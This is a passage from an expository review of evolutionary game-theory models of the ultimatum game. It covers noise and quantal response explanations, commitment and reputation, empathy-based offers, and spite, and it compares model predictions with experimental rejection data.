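The two groups also disagree about whether selection is likely to be weak. Rand and colleagues suggest that the ultimatum game may represent a small part of what affects people's success. Schank and Miller reply that dividing resources is essential to human fitness, so weak selection in the model needs a justification. They say Hintze and Hertwig avoided extremely weak selection in *The Evolution of Generosity in the Ultimatum Game* (2016) by letting players evolve the ability to recognise kin.

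### Selfish players who make mistakes

People in experiments may want as much money as possible but be bad at getting it, in which case there is no reluctance to explain. Economists describe such players with a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player is more likely to choose options that earn more, given what the others do, but never chooses any option with certainty. A number *λ* measures how reliably players choose the better option. At *λ* = 0 they choose at random, and as *λ* grows they approach a Nash equilibrium.

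The concept takes two forms in the ultimatum game, depending on what a responder chooses. In the agent form, she decides about each offer separately. Accepting an offer of *x* earns *x* and refusing it earns nothing, so she accepts with probability

exp(*λx*) / (1 + exp(*λx*))

She accepts an offer of zero exactly half the time, because she has no reason to prefer either answer. She accepts any positive offer more than half the time, whatever the value of *λ*.

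The agent form also limits how high offers can go. A proposer who offers *x* earns (1 − *x*) times the probability of acceptance. When *λ* is 2 or less, responders react so little to the size of an offer that the best offer is zero. As *λ* increases, the best offer rises to about 22% of the sum when *λ* is close to 6, then falls towards zero as responders come to accept almost any offer. The most common offer therefore cannot exceed about 22%, roughly half of what proposers typically offer in laboratories.

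In the normal form, the responder instead chooses a minimum acceptable offer for the whole game. Her average payoff is the sum of all offers at or above that minimum, each weighted by how often proposers make it. Raising the minimum can only remove terms from this sum, so higher minimums earn less and are always rarer than lower ones in equilibrium.

For example, suppose 10% of proposers offer a tenth, 30% offer three tenths and 60% offer half. A responder who accepts everything earns 0.40 on average. One who insists on at least three tenths earns 0.39, and one who insists on half earns 0.30. If *λ* is 8 and these are the only three minimums available, 42% of responders choose the lowest, 39% the middle one and 19% the highest. A smaller *λ* would bring the three shares closer together, but no value of *λ* would make the highest minimum the most common.

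Both predictions concern the whole pattern of responses, so they provide a harder test than an average, which can be misleading. In one of Schank and Miller's simulations with frequent mutation, the average offer and average minimum acceptable offer were similar to those in experiments, but players refused more than 27% of offers of half or more, compared with about 4% in experiments.

### What responders do in experiments

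To test the agent form, Akdeniz and van Veelen, in the 2022 version of their paper, pooled 1,496 decisions from eleven earlier papers in which responders reacted to an actual offer. They left out the highest stakes. They then fitted two curves to the data. One had to start at 50% acceptance for an offer of zero, as the agent form requires, and the other could start anywhere. The table shows the acceptance rates implied by their estimates.

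| Offer | Curve starting at 50% | Curve free to start anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 26% |
| 10% | 62% | 43% |
| 20% | 72% | 61% |
| 40% | 87% | 88% |

The second curve fits significantly better (*p* < 0.001). It implies that responders refuse offers below about 14% of the sum more than half the time. A selfish person should accept such offers more than half the time, even if they often make mistakes.

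The statistical test somewhat overstates the certainty, because 570 of the decisions come from the Slovak experiment, where each responder decided ten times, and decisions by the same person are not independent evidence. But the 2006 study by Henrich and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since more than half of its responders refused a tenth of the sum. Few responders refused it in five of the populations, and selfish players who make few mistakes could match those results.

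For the normal form, Akdeniz and van Veelen used data from eight papers, in which 2,545 people either stated the minimum offer they would accept or decided in advance about every possible offer. More people chose minimums between a quarter and a half of the sum than minimums below a quarter, and zero was far from the most common choice. If higher minimums were always rarer, more people would have chosen minimums below a quarter.

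Rand and colleagues had also considered such distributions, but the few studies they found had conflicting results. One had a single peak, while another had peaks at zero and at half. Even the two-peaked distribution contradicts the normal form, in which higher minimums are always rarer, because minimums of half were more common than some smaller ones.

Selfish people making random mistakes would not produce these distributions. Responders seem to weigh the money against something else, such as a dislike of accepting an unfair offer. The same data can help narrow down the possible explanations of how they came to have such a dislike.

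### From mistakes to evolution

In the 1995 and 2013 models, a responder with a lower minimum never earns less than one with a higher minimum when both face the same proposers. So unless mutation favours higher minimums, selection should make them rarer than lower ones. Akdeniz and van Veelen find this pattern in the settled states of both models, with global and with local mutation. More noise raises the average minimum by flattening the distribution, but doesn't move its peak away from zero.

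In the mini-ultimatum game with unbiased mistakes, for example, noise kept rejecters in the population but could not make them a majority.

In the published version of their paper, Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that the observed distributions do not fit the 1995 model, the 2013 model, or any other model in which rejecting brings no fitness benefit. They exempt models of commitment, in which a disposition to reject can increase fitness if proposers notice it and offer more.

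The conclusion is convincing for populations that have settled into a balance between selection and unbiased mutation, but "any other model" is too broad if taken literally. In the replicator dynamics without mistakes, a population that starts with 90% high offers and 80% of responders rejecting low ones ends with all offers high and 79% of responders still willing to reject, even though rejecting never benefits anyone in that population.

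Uriarte's model is another exception, in which loyalty to a strategy can leave everyone rejecting low offers. Neither example explains why rejection was common initially or why players were loyal to it, but both show that the distribution of minimums depends on more than whether rejecting increases a player's payoff.

### What a defender of noise could reply

A defender of explanations from noise could point out that mistakes may be biased. Suppose responders and proposers in the mini-ultimatum game make mistakes equally often, but four fifths of mistaken responders end up rejecting low offers. If mistakes are rare, the population then has a stable state in which nearly all offers are high and about 71% of responders would reject a low one.

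This would fit a distribution in which high minimums are common, but the fit would depend on an assumption about mistakes that needs its own evidence. The explanation also works only if offers are already high, because a habit of demanding half could not by itself raise the low offers in the 40-unit game.

Responders may also be more careless about offers they rarely see, so they could refuse a rare high offer more often than a common low one. Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that this could change the order of acceptance rates. But carelessness alone wouldn't explain why people refuse very small offers more than half the time, since at worst it makes acceptance and refusal equally likely.

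Populations of rejecters might also last longer than others when groups are small. A newcomer who makes low offers does badly among people who refuse them, so these populations are harder to take over, even though each member would earn slightly more by accepting. Akdeniz and van Veelen's argument compares the payoffs of individual responders and doesn't directly rule this out. But the calculation above shows that in the 2013 model, this protection isn't enough to make high minimums the most common when selection is very weak.

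Schank and Miller may pose a more serious challenge. In their simulations, players live in groups and can reproduce only after a minimum number of games since their last offspring. With a mutation rate of 1% and fairly ordinary group sizes, average offers exceeded 40%, and the distributions of offers and minimum acceptable offers had shapes similar to those in experiments.

Schank and Miller attribute the high offers to the harm of being refused. Groups with many rejections produce fewer offspring, while a proposer who earns extra money from low offers still has to wait before reproducing. This does not explain why high minimums persist, and their simulations do not test separately whether a responder ever gains by refusing. If no responder does, the model is a counterexample to Akdeniz and van Veelen's general conclusion. If some do, for instance because a refusal hurts a competitor, the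 model is not an explanation from noise alone.

The most natural reply is that people bring their minimum acceptable offers from other kinds of bargaining, as Gale and colleagues suggest. A laboratory game played once for small stakes may be too unusual to change habits people have practised for years. The distribution of minimums would then reflect what worked in that other bargaining, and noise would be needed only to explain why learning in the laboratory doesn't remove it.

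Such habits would have to be fairly specific. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite experiments in which rejections depended on whether a person or a computer had chosen the offer, and on what else the proposer could have offered. A general dislike of unequal outcomes would not produce these differences. They add that most models of how people evolved not to be purely selfish use the prisoner's dilemma. In those models altruism, or perhaps spite, evolves, but a dislike of inequality does not.

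Anyone who makes this reply also gives up the claim that noise is a sufficient explanation. If people learned to refuse low offers in everyday bargaining because refusing led to better terms, then rejection did bring a benefit, though not in the game that experimenters observe. For example, a buyer who walks away from a bad price may get a better one the next day from a seller who remembers the refusal.

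## Being known to reject: reputation and commitment

Sellers who hear that a buyer walks away from bad prices may offer better ones, even if they have never dealt with that buyer. Someone with such a reputation can therefore lose money on every rejection and still earn more overall than someone who accepts everything.

### Anger as a commitment

The economist Robert Frank developed this idea in the 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, building on Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining. In one of Frank's examples, a thief wants a briefcase worth $200, and its owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court over it. If the thief thinks the owner cares only about money, he can expect to get away with stealing it. If he expects the owner to be furious and go to court anyway, he is safer leaving the briefcase alone. That expectation deters the theft, so the owner never has to go to court.

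A cool-headed owner could threaten to sue, but the thief would have no reason to believe him, since suing would cost more than the briefcase is worth. Anger makes the threat believable because the owner doesn't choose whether to feel it. Frank argued that such emotions commit people to actions that are against their interests at the time, and that people benefit when others foresee this and treat them better.

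Akdeniz and Van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, apply the theory to the ultimatum game. If two players divide 4 euros and the proposer knows that the responder will refuse anything below 2, a proposer who cares only about money will offer 2. Being someone who rejects low offers can therefore increase the responder's fitness, even though each actual rejection reduces it.

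A willingness to reject low offers can bring a responder better offers only if proposers can tell, at least some of the time, who would reject. In the models of the previous sections they could not, so responders never got better offers this way.

### Reputation in the mini-ultimatum game

Nowak and colleagues showed that fairness can evolve if proposers have some information about which offers a responder has accepted before. The mini-ultimatum game shows how much information they need. Suppose that a share *x* of proposers normally make the high offer, but make the low one if they learn that the responder accepts low offers. The other proposers always make the low offer. Let *y* be the share of responders who accept low offers, and *k* the chance that a proposer of the first type learns this about such a responder.

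Responders who reject low offers earn 2 from the first kind of proposer and nothing from the second, or 2*x* on average. Responders who accept them earn 2 − *k* from the first kind and 1 from the second. Rejecters therefore earn more if *kx* is greater than 1 − *x*, or

*k* > (1 − *x*)/*x*

If 5% of proposers always make low offers, rejecting is advantageous when *k* is above about 5.3%. If a third of them do, *k* must be above one half.

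Selection can now favour rejecters, unlike in the model without information. When everyone normally makes the high offer, high-accept players earn *k* less than high-reject players because some proposers take advantage of them. Drift and failed invasions no longer steadily erode the willingness to reject.

Information also helps proposers who normally make high offers, since they can keep 3 when they recognise someone who will accept 1. They earn 2 + *ky* on average, compared with 3*y* for those who always make low offers. Under the replicator dynamics with separate populations, the quantity that stays constant along each path is now

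*x*(1 − *x*)ᵏ / [*y*²(1 − *y*)¹⁻ᵏ]

When *k* is zero, this expression is the same as before, and a third of starting points lead to high offers. The share rises to about 42% when *k* is 0.1, 65% when it is 0.5 and 89% when it is 1. Reputation makes high offers more likely and much more secure once they are common, but a population that starts with mostly low offers and few rejecters can still get stuck at low offers.

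The calculation simplifies by treating *k* as fixed. If proposers learn about responders only by hearing what offers those responders have accepted, then once low offers stop, nobody can be seen accepting one. Reputation keeps working only if someone occasionally makes a low offer.

### Reputation with many possible offers

Nowak and colleagues built such offers into a simulation in which each player has a usual offer and a minimum acceptable offer, both between 0 and 1. A proposer makes her usual offer unless she knows the responder has accepted less, in which case she offers the lowest amount she knows the responder has accepted. Occasionally she offers up to 0.1 less than usual to test whether the responder will accept.

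Without information about past deals, selection drives both numbers close to zero. With enough information, the population can evolve towards fair offers instead.

To see why a responder might refuse a test offer, suppose that the usual offer is 0.4 and someone offers her 0.32. If she refuses, she loses 0.32. If she accepts, every later proposer who hears about it will offer her 0.08 less than usual. She therefore gains by refusing if more than four later proposers would have heard that she accepted.

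Reputation gives a responder more reason to refuse small offers than moderate ones. Accepting 0.1 would cost her 0.3 with each later proposer who heard about it, so refusing pays if even one would hear. Refusing 0.2 pays only if more than one would hear, and refusing 0.3 only if more than three would. This pattern fits the finding that rejections become more common as offers shrink.

### The restriction that keeps the result at half

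In the simulation, a player's usual offer and minimum acceptable offer cannot add up to more than 1, so a proposer must try to keep at least as much for herself as she would insist on as a responder. Someone who insists on 0.6 can offer at most 0.4.

Requiring a player's offer and minimum to add up to no more than 1 sounds reasonable, but it has a large effect on the result. If everyone uses the same strategy and offers are accepted, the offer must be at least as large as the minimum. The minimum therefore cannot exceed one half, so responders can insist on at most an equal split.

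Nothing else in the model singles out one half. A responder who accepts less than the usual offer risks getting lower offers later, whether the usual offer is 0.4 or 0.6. The simulation is good evidence that reputation can raise offers well above the minimum, but weaker evidence that it leads to equal division.

In *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game*, Debove and colleagues reran the simulation with and without the restriction and discussed the effects of the restriction. Akdeniz and van Veelen dropped it from their own version to see whether strategies that satisfy it would evolve anyway.

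### When proposers sometimes detect the minimum

Their version also leaves out how proposers get their information, which could come from gossip, a facial expression or something else. With probability *s*, a proposer knows the responder's minimum acceptable offer. Otherwise she knows nothing about the responder.

Each player has three traits, all between 0 and 1. The first is the offer she makes when she doesn't know the responder's minimum. The second is the minimum she accepts as a responder. The third is the highest minimum she will match when she knows what the responder will accept. In the original model, proposers only lowered their offers in response to information, but here they can also raise them for a demanding responder. All three traits change by local mutation.

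When *s* is zero, this is the earlier finite-population model with local mutation, and offers and minimums both stay low. The highest minimum that proposers would match doesn't affect payoffs, so it drifts and averages one half.

As *s* increases, the average minimum rises, and the offers of uninformed proposers rise with it. Even a small chance of detection can make raising a minimum worthwhile. Suppose a responder raises hers from 0.30 to 0.31. She gains 0.01 whenever a proposer detects and matches the new minimum, but loses about 0.30 whenever an uninformed proposer offers an amount between the two. If one uninformed offer in 500 falls in that range, she gains on average when *s* is above about 6%. If one in 100 does, *s* must be above about 23%.

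Once minimums rise, an uninformed proposer does better by offering more, because more responders refuse the old offer. Responders who would have accepted less also benefit, as long as proposers do not learn that they would.

When *s* is 1, responders have the advantage. A proposer who sees that a responder insists on 0.9 can offer that much and keep 0.1, or refuse and get nothing. She does best by matching any minimum below 1, just as a responder in the ordinary game does best by accepting any positive offer. The population therefore evolves to the reverse of the outcome without detection, with responders demanding nearly everything and proposers agreeing. The offer that proposers would make without information no longer matters, so this is now the trait that drifts around one half.

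In the simulations, the average uninformed offer always stayed above the average minimum when *s* was 0.7 or less. When *s* was 0.8 or more, it sometimes fell below the minimum, because proposers so rarely lacked information that selection on their uninformed offers was weak. Offers in experiments are usually higher than minimums, so intermediate detection fits the experimental results better than near-complete detection.

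Matching the average offer in experiments would not be strong evidence for the model, because someone could probably tune *s* to give the right average, as with the intensity of selection in the earlier model. But *s* has the advantage that experimenters can try to measure how well people recognise rejecters.

The model also avoids the main problem with explanations from noise. A higher minimum acceptable offer can increase a responder's payoff, so it need not be rarer than a lower one. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that the experimental distributions do not rule out commitment, but this does not mean that the distributions support it.

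### Why responders do not demand nearly everything

If commitment can give responders most of the money, we need to explain why offers above half are rare. Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that proposers can commit more easily than responders. A responder's commitment has to be visible before the offer, while a proposer commits by making the offer, which leaves the responder to choose between that amount and nothing. Responders might also learn the most that a proposer is willing to give and lower their demands to match. If they always knew this, the advantage would return to the proposers.

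This explains why responders might not get most of the money, but not why the split should be nearly equal. The split depends on how easily each side can commit and how well each can tell what the other will do, and the model does not determine either.

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tests what people do when they can make binding commitments. Students divided 12 euros in 16 rounds with different partners. In the ordinary version, proposers could not see the responder's minimum. In a second version, the responder set a binding minimum that the proposer saw before making an offer. In a third, both players could commit in advance. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing, so a responder who cared only about money should have demanded 10.

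Responders demanded more when proposers could see their minimum. By the last round of the version in which only responders could commit, visible minimums were about 2.7 euros higher than hidden ones, and responders earned about 2.3 euros more per game than in the ordinary version. But across the two versions with commitment, the average demand was only about 6.4 euros. No responder demanded 10, although seven proposers in the ordinary game tried at least once to keep 10 or more.

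Part of the reason may be that large demands were risky. A proposer facing a demand for 9 euros would keep 3 by agreeing and 2 by refusing, so refusing cost only 1 euro. Chlaß and Miettinen themselves favour explanations based on reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities. If they are right, a sense of fairness limits how far people exploit commitment, so commitment alone would not explain the equal split.

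### Who wants to be recognised

The model fixes the chance that a proposer detects a responder's minimum, but in real life that chance depends partly on what people choose to show. Proposers want to know each responder's minimum, and responders with high minimums want them to know it. Responders with unusually low minimums would rather hide them, because a proposer who found out would offer less. Akdeniz and van Veelen therefore expect detection to evolve. Hiding may not work well if responders with high minimums reveal them, since proposers can then guess that anyone who doesn't will accept less.

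A better strategy for someone with a low minimum is to pretend to have a high one. In the mini-ultimatum game, a convincing pretender gets the same offers as a real rejecter, but also earns 1 unit by accepting whenever someone makes a low offer anyway. Pretenders earn more than real rejecters as long as low offers occur, so they can spread.

As responders who only pretend to be committed spread, looking committed becomes less valuable. If more than two thirds of the responders who look like rejecters are pretending, a low offer to one of them earns the proposer more than 2 on average, and it no longer pays to be generous. In their 2021 review, Akdeniz and Van Veelen argue that once pretending is possible, neither a population of truly committed responders nor one without any commitment is stable. They expect a continuing struggle between proposers, committed responders and those who fake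 commitment.

Frank answered that emotions are hard to fake. Few people can turn red or control every muscle in their face at will, so a display of real anger is more convincing than a verbal threat. This makes commitment possible but does not explain why natural selection has not produced better actors. Commitment could last if faking remains imperfect or puts the faker at a disadvantage. Experiments could test how well people can fake anger.

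### Offering what you would accept

Models based on empathy, in which people offer exactly what they would accept themselves, produce equal splits without giving proposers any information about responders. *A Generalized Adaptive Dynamics Framework can Describe the Evolutionary Ultimatum Game* (Page and Nowak, 2001) compared a population with this rule to one without it.

Both simulations had 100 players, who reproduced in proportion to their payoffs and passed on their strategies with small random changes. When offers and minimums could evolve separately, both fell close to zero. When each player's offer had to equal their minimum, the population moved towards an equal split.

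As in the earlier contest between players who offer exactly what they demand, the more demanding player earns more than the other when both demands are below one half, and less when both are above it. For example, if one player offers and demands 0.31 and the other 0.30, the first earns 0.69 over the two games and the second earns 0.31.

For a population whose strategies are spread evenly over a narrow range of width *ε* around *p*, Page and Nowak describe the change in *p*, after rescaling time, as

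d*p*/d*t* = 1 − 2*p* − *ε*/2

The population comes to rest at *p* = 1/2 − *ε*/4, which is close to half when the range is narrow.

The model does explain why an even split evolves. Every strategy of offering and demanding the same amount is a Nash equilibrium when everyone uses it, so the rule alone does not favour one half over any other division. Selection favours one half because players take both roles, and being slightly more demanding is advantageous only as long as the proposer keeps the larger share.

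But the rule also excludes the strategies that would undermine fairness. In the example above, a high-accept player who offered 0.31 but accepted 0.30 would earn 0.99 against the less demanding player, compared with 0.69 for someone who also demanded 0.31. Without the rule, high-accept players spread and minimum acceptable offers fall.

Page and Nowak suggest that people might follow the rule because they don't know what the other player will accept and use their own minimum as a reasonable guess. This could explain why someone's offer depends on their own minimum, but not why they would keep a high minimum when lowering it would earn them more money. A person who lowered her minimum could also notice that others still refused her smaller offers, and stop using it to guess what they would accept.

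They add that fairness evolves even if only a small fraction of players offer the least they would accept themselves, which makes the assumption less demanding. The strict form of the rule still conflicts with experiments, in which people typically offer more than their own minimum. These models explain why judging others by oneself might lead to an equal split, but not why players judge others that way.

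### Do people refuse more when others can find out?

Most experiments keep players anonymous, so they measure how much money responders lose by rejecting offers but not how much a reputation for rejecting them earns. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher removed this limitation in an experiment they reported in 2003. In one of its two conditions, but not the other, proposers could see what their current responder had accepted or rejected in earlier games with other people.

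Responders set higher minimums when proposers could see their record. We would expect this if people understand that a reputation for refusing can bring better offers. But someone who cares only about money would also refuse low offers early to get better ones later, so the increase is not evidence of anger or any other lasting disposition.

The condition without reputations is more informative about dispositions, because rejecting an offer there could not improve later ones. Responders' minimum acceptable offers were lower than in the other condition, but still above zero. In their 2021 review, Akdeniz and Van Veelen interpret this as a sign that some responders are truly committed. They add that pretending to be tough is only worthwhile if some people really are.

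The experiment shows that both calculation and a more stable reluctance to accept low offers affect people's decisions, but it does not show that the reluctance evolved because of its effect on reputation. People who dislike unfairness for some other reason would also refuse some offers when nobody could find out, and would have an additional reason to refuse when others could find out.

### Can people tell who will reject?

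Reputation requires a record of past behaviour, but in Frank's theory people can also recognise a stranger's disposition. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested this in *Predictably Angry* (2018). They photographed responders before telling them which game they would play, and filmed them with webcams during the game. They then showed other people pairs of photographs, one of a responder who had rejected a low offer and one of a responder who had accepted it.

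The observers did better than chance at guessing who had rejected the offer, according to the 2021 review by Akdeniz and Van Veelen. The photographs were taken before the responders knew about the game, so they could not have shown a reaction to the offer or an attempt to look tough. A person's appearance therefore seems to give some indication of how they will respond.

Observers could beat chance with little skill. If they recognised the rejecter in one pair out of ten and guessed in the rest, they would be right 55% of the time. But the models do not assume much skill either, since even a small chance of detection can favour higher minimums if few offers fall just below them. A more important gap is that the observers chose between two photographs knowing that exactly one of the two people had rejected, which is easier than judging one stranger.

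Detection also has to change what proposers offer. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* describes an ultimatum game in which proposers saw a written threat together with a film clip of an angry or neutral face. The threat demanded either an equal split or 70% of the money. An angry face led to higher offers when the threat demanded 70%, but made no difference when it demanded half.

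This fits Frank's theory well. Proposers could easily believe that a responder would refuse an offer of less than half, so anger added nothing. A threat to refuse anything below 70% is harder to believe, and anger made it more convincing. The result also suggests that anger can support unfair demands. This is a problem for commitment as an explanation of fairness, but not as an explanation of rejection.

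One of the two experiments found that faces reveal something about who will reject, and the other found that proposers offer more to people who look angry. The evolutionary argument depends on whether people who tend to reject low offers earn more over many encounters, after subtracting what their refusals cost them, and neither experiment measured this.

### Rejecting when nobody will know

The most obvious objection to the theory is that people also reject low offers in anonymous one-shot games, where a refusal cannot affect their reputation and the proposer cannot see their face. If people reject in order to be known as rejecters, they should accept any offer when nobody can find out.

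One answer is that a commitment is useful only if people can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient. People feel angry at a low offer whether or not anyone is watching. Their anger helped them in past encounters where others could anticipate it, but in an anonymous laboratory it only leads them to give up money.

A person who got angry at low offers only when others could find out would do better than one who always got angry at them, because she would have the same reputation and could still take the money in private. The models exclude this strategy by giving each player a single minimum acceptable offer for all encounters. If players could have one minimum for when proposers knew it and another for when they did not, selection would again favour accepting every offer in the second case.

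Whether someone who rejects low offers in public but accepts them in private could have evolved depends on how proposers learn about responders. If proposers know only what a responder has done in public, this strategy should work well. If they read a responder's disposition from their face or manner, it may not, because a person who calculates when to be angry might look different from one who simply gets angry. The objection is therefore stronger against a pure reputation account than against Frank's version of the theory.

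A responder who wrongly thinks her choice is private could also lose more than she gains by accepting a low offer. Suppose she would lose 20 units in later offers if people heard that she had accepted 1 unit. She should then refuse whenever the chance of their hearing is above 5%. If our ancestors could rarely be that sure of their privacy, a general tendency to refuse low offers would have lost them little. But we don't know how often they could be that sure, and people in modern experiments do distinguish between situations. Fehr and Fischbacher's responders lowered the minimum offer they would accept when proposers could not see their record, and people playing other games adjust to how likely they are to meet the same partner again.

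Rejections in anonymous games are therefore compatible with commitment, but they do not favor it over other theories. Any theory in which people have a lasting dislike of low offers would predict these rejections, including one in which responders simply want the proposer to earn less.

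## Spite: rejecting in order to lower the other player's payoff

A responder who refuses 1 unit out of 4 loses that unit, but the proposer loses 3. Biologists call this spite, which means accepting a loss in order to impose one on someone else. Selection can favour spite even though nobody ends up with more, because a type's share of the population depends on how much it earns compared with other types. A type can therefore spread by losing less than its competitors do.

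### How many competitors there are

If three people compete with one another and one refuses the low offer in the mini-ultimatum game, she loses 1 unit and the proposer loses 3. The other two therefore lose 1.5 on average, so she gains half a unit relative to their average. With five people, the other four lose only 0.75 on average, and she falls behind. In a population of *n*, refusing puts her ahead of the average of the others only if 3/(*n* − 1) > 1, so *n* must be below 4. If the split is nine to one, the condition is 9/(*n* − 1) > 1, and *n* must be below 10.

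| Offer out of 10 | Responder's loss | Proposer's loss | Population size at which refusing puts the responder ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 or fewer |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 or fewer |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 or fewer |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | None |

Spite gives people a reason to refuse small offers more readily than large ones, as they do in experiments. But a responder who refuses more than half loses more than the proposer does, so spite doesn't explain why some Au and Gnau responders refused such offers.

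The benefit of spite depends on how many people the responder competes with, which may differ from how many they bargain with. A refusal helps all of the proposer's competitors, but of these only the responder gives up money. West, Gardner and colleagues make the related point in *Cooperation and the scale of competition in humans* that selection favours cooperation less when the people who interact also compete with each other for resources. In the population of 100 that Rand and colleagues simulated, refusing improves a responder's relative payoff only if the offer is below 1% of the sum, so spite explains almost none of their results.

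### A desire for revenge that nobody can see

Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, used this effect to explain how people could come to enjoy refusing unfair offers. In the indirect evolutionary approach, preferences evolve instead of behaviour. People choose rationally given what they want, and preferences spread if the people who have them earn more. Güth and Yaari had proposed the approach in 1992, with a model in which players could recognise each other's preferences. Huck and Oechssler doubted that people can usually do this, because every responder would gain by appearing vengeful.

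Their own model has two kinds of people. Ordinary people care only about their own share. Vengeful people also get satisfaction from refusing an unfair offer. This satisfaction outweighs the money they lose, but it does not increase their reproductive success. Neither kind cares about treating others fairly, so everyone makes whichever offer earns them more. Everyone knows how many people in their group are vengeful, but not which ones.

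Suppose each of five people plays every other person twice, once as proposer and once as responder. They divide 10 units in each game, and the proposer can offer either 5 or 1. An accepted low offer earns the proposer 9, compared with 5 for a high offer, so the high offer is better if at least four ninths of the proposer's partners are vengeful.

| Vengeful people in the group | Offer by ordinary people | Offer by vengeful people | Ordinary person's average payoff per game | Vengeful person's average payoff per game |
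|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.88 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

A single vengeful person earns nothing as a responder because she refuses low offers, but all four of her partners accept the low offers she makes. Each ordinary person loses 9 units when she refuses, and so ends up with less than she does. When two people are vengeful, half of an ordinary person's possible partners would refuse a low offer, so ordinary people switch to high offers. A vengeful person has only one possible partner who is vengeful, so she still makes low offers. Once three people are vengeful, everyone makes high offers, nobody refuses, and both kinds earn the same.

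In a group of twelve, a single vengeful person would earn 4.50 and the others 4.59, so selection would remove her. Vengeful people could survive in such a group only if enough of them were present at the start to deter low offers.

In small groups, drift threatens high offers less than it does in the earlier models. If the number of vengeful people falls by chance, some proposers return to low offers, and vengeful people again earn more than the others.

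Huck and Oechssler get the opposite result when people inherit fixed strategies, because drift can then undermine high offers, as in the earlier models. Returning to high offers takes two mutations, because a player who rejects low offers must appear and spread before a player who makes high offers appears. When only preferences evolve, the second mutation is unnecessary, because proposers raise their offers as soon as enough people are vengeful. The explanation therefore depends on proposers knowing how many people in their group are vengeful. Huck and Oechssler call this a demanding assumption, though they suspect the result would hold even if proposers learned of changes one period late.

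They also extend the model to a large population divided into groups that split when they reach a maximum size. If that size is below the limit (ten for a nine-to-one split), nearly everyone makes high offers in the long run when mutations are very rare. If groups can be larger, some may end up with high offers and others with low offers that everyone accepts.

Competition between groups works against spite, but the result for small groups still holds. The one vengeful person in the example earns 4.50, while people in a group where everyone accepts low offers average 5. Her whole group could therefore shrink even though she does better than its other members. Huck and Oechssler's proof allows for this, since it requires only that one mutation can turn a low-offer group into a high-offer group, while the reverse takes at least two. The proof does not show how long the change would take.

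A more serious limitation is that proposers can choose only between an equal split and one very low offer. In a group of 20, refusing an offer raises a responder's payoff relative to the group average only if the offer is below 5%. If proposers could offer any amount, this kind of selection would probably raise offers only to about 5%. Small groups therefore explain the refusal of tiny offers much better than they explain equal division.

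### Meeting other types more often than chance

Spite can also spread in larger populations if it mostly harms players of other types. Forber and Smead studied this with the four types in the mini-ultimatum game. They call the low-reject type spiteful because these players, in either role, minimise what the other player gets.

Let *r* be the strength of negative assortment. With probability *r*, a player meets someone of a different type, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If π(*i*, *j*) is what type *i* earns against type *j*, the average payoff of type *i* is

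*f*ᵢ = (1 − *r*) Σⱼ *x*ⱼ π(*i*, *j*) + *r* Σⱼ≠ᵢ [*x*ⱼ/(1 − *x*ᵢ)] π(*i*, *j*)

The shares of the types then change according to the replicator dynamics.

Suppose a few low-reject players enter a population of low-accept players. With the payoffs used throughout, low-accept players earn 4 against their own type and 1 against low-reject players. They meet low-reject players with a probability of about *r*, so they earn about 4 − 3*r* on average. Low-reject players almost always meet low-accept players and earn 3, so they spread if *r* is greater than 1/3. In general, they spread if *r* is greater than the responder's loss from a rejection divided by the proposer's loss. For a nine-to-one split, the threshold is 1/9.

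As low-reject players spread, making high offers starts to pay. Over the two roles, a high-accept player earns 3 against a low-reject player, while a low-accept player earns 1 and another low-reject player earns nothing. High-accept players cannot take over completely, because people who make low offers earn 5 against them. The population can instead settle on a stable mixture of low-reject and high-accept players. For a nine-to-one split, the share of low-reject players in this mixture is

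0.4 × (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)

and the mixture is stable when *r* is between 1/14 and 3/7.

Forber and Smead ran 10,000 simulations with this split for each of several values of *r*, then repeated them with a mutation rate of one in a thousand.

| Negative assortment, *r* | Populations ending with only low-accept players | Populations ending with low-reject and high-accept players | Average share of high offers | Average share of high offers with mutation |
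|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 0% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 71% | 0% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 14% | 34% | 6% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 73% | 61% | 47% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 74% | 56% | 41% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 76% | 44% | 27% |

The remaining populations ended with high-accept and high-reject players. High offers were most common at *r* = 0.15, just above the threshold of 1/9. Stronger negative assortment increases the share of low-reject players, who make low offers, in the mixture. Mutation eliminated the populations in which everyone made high offers, as it had without assortment, but not the mixture with low-reject players. Positive assortment had almost no effect on the outcome.

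In this model, unlike most of the earlier ones, rejections continue after the population has settled. At *r* = 0.15, responders in the mixture refuse about a quarter of all offers. But 54% of players offer only a tenth of the sum, so the average offer is about 28%, well below the 40% typical of experiments.

These refusals also do little to enforce fairness. Forber and Smead distinguish spite from punishment, which is directed at people who violate an expectation. A refusal punishes a departure from the norm in a population where everyone makes high offers, but in the mixture low offers are common, and the people who refuse them also make them.

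Keeping *r* constant is a problem when low-reject players are rare. Suppose they make up 1% of a large population of low-accept players and *r* is 0.2. Low-accept players then meet them in about 21% of their games, which is possible only if each low-reject player plays about 21 times as often as everyone else. If everyone played equally often, low-reject players could spread under a nine-to-one split only once they exceeded a tenth of the population, even if they never met each other. Forber and Smead acknowledge that a constant *r* is an idealisation that may not fit every source of assortment.

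Small populations create some negative assortment without this problem. Nobody can play against herself, so each player has one fewer possible partner of her own type than players of other types do. Forber and Smead put this effect at 1/(*n* − 1), which exceeds 1/9 when *n* is below 10, the same limit as before.

### Refusing generous offers and favouring one's own kind

Some later models include responders who refuse offers above half. In *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, Zhang and Fu (2018) let proposers offer almost nothing, half, or slightly more than half. Responders could accept every offer, refuse only the low one, or refuse both unequal offers.

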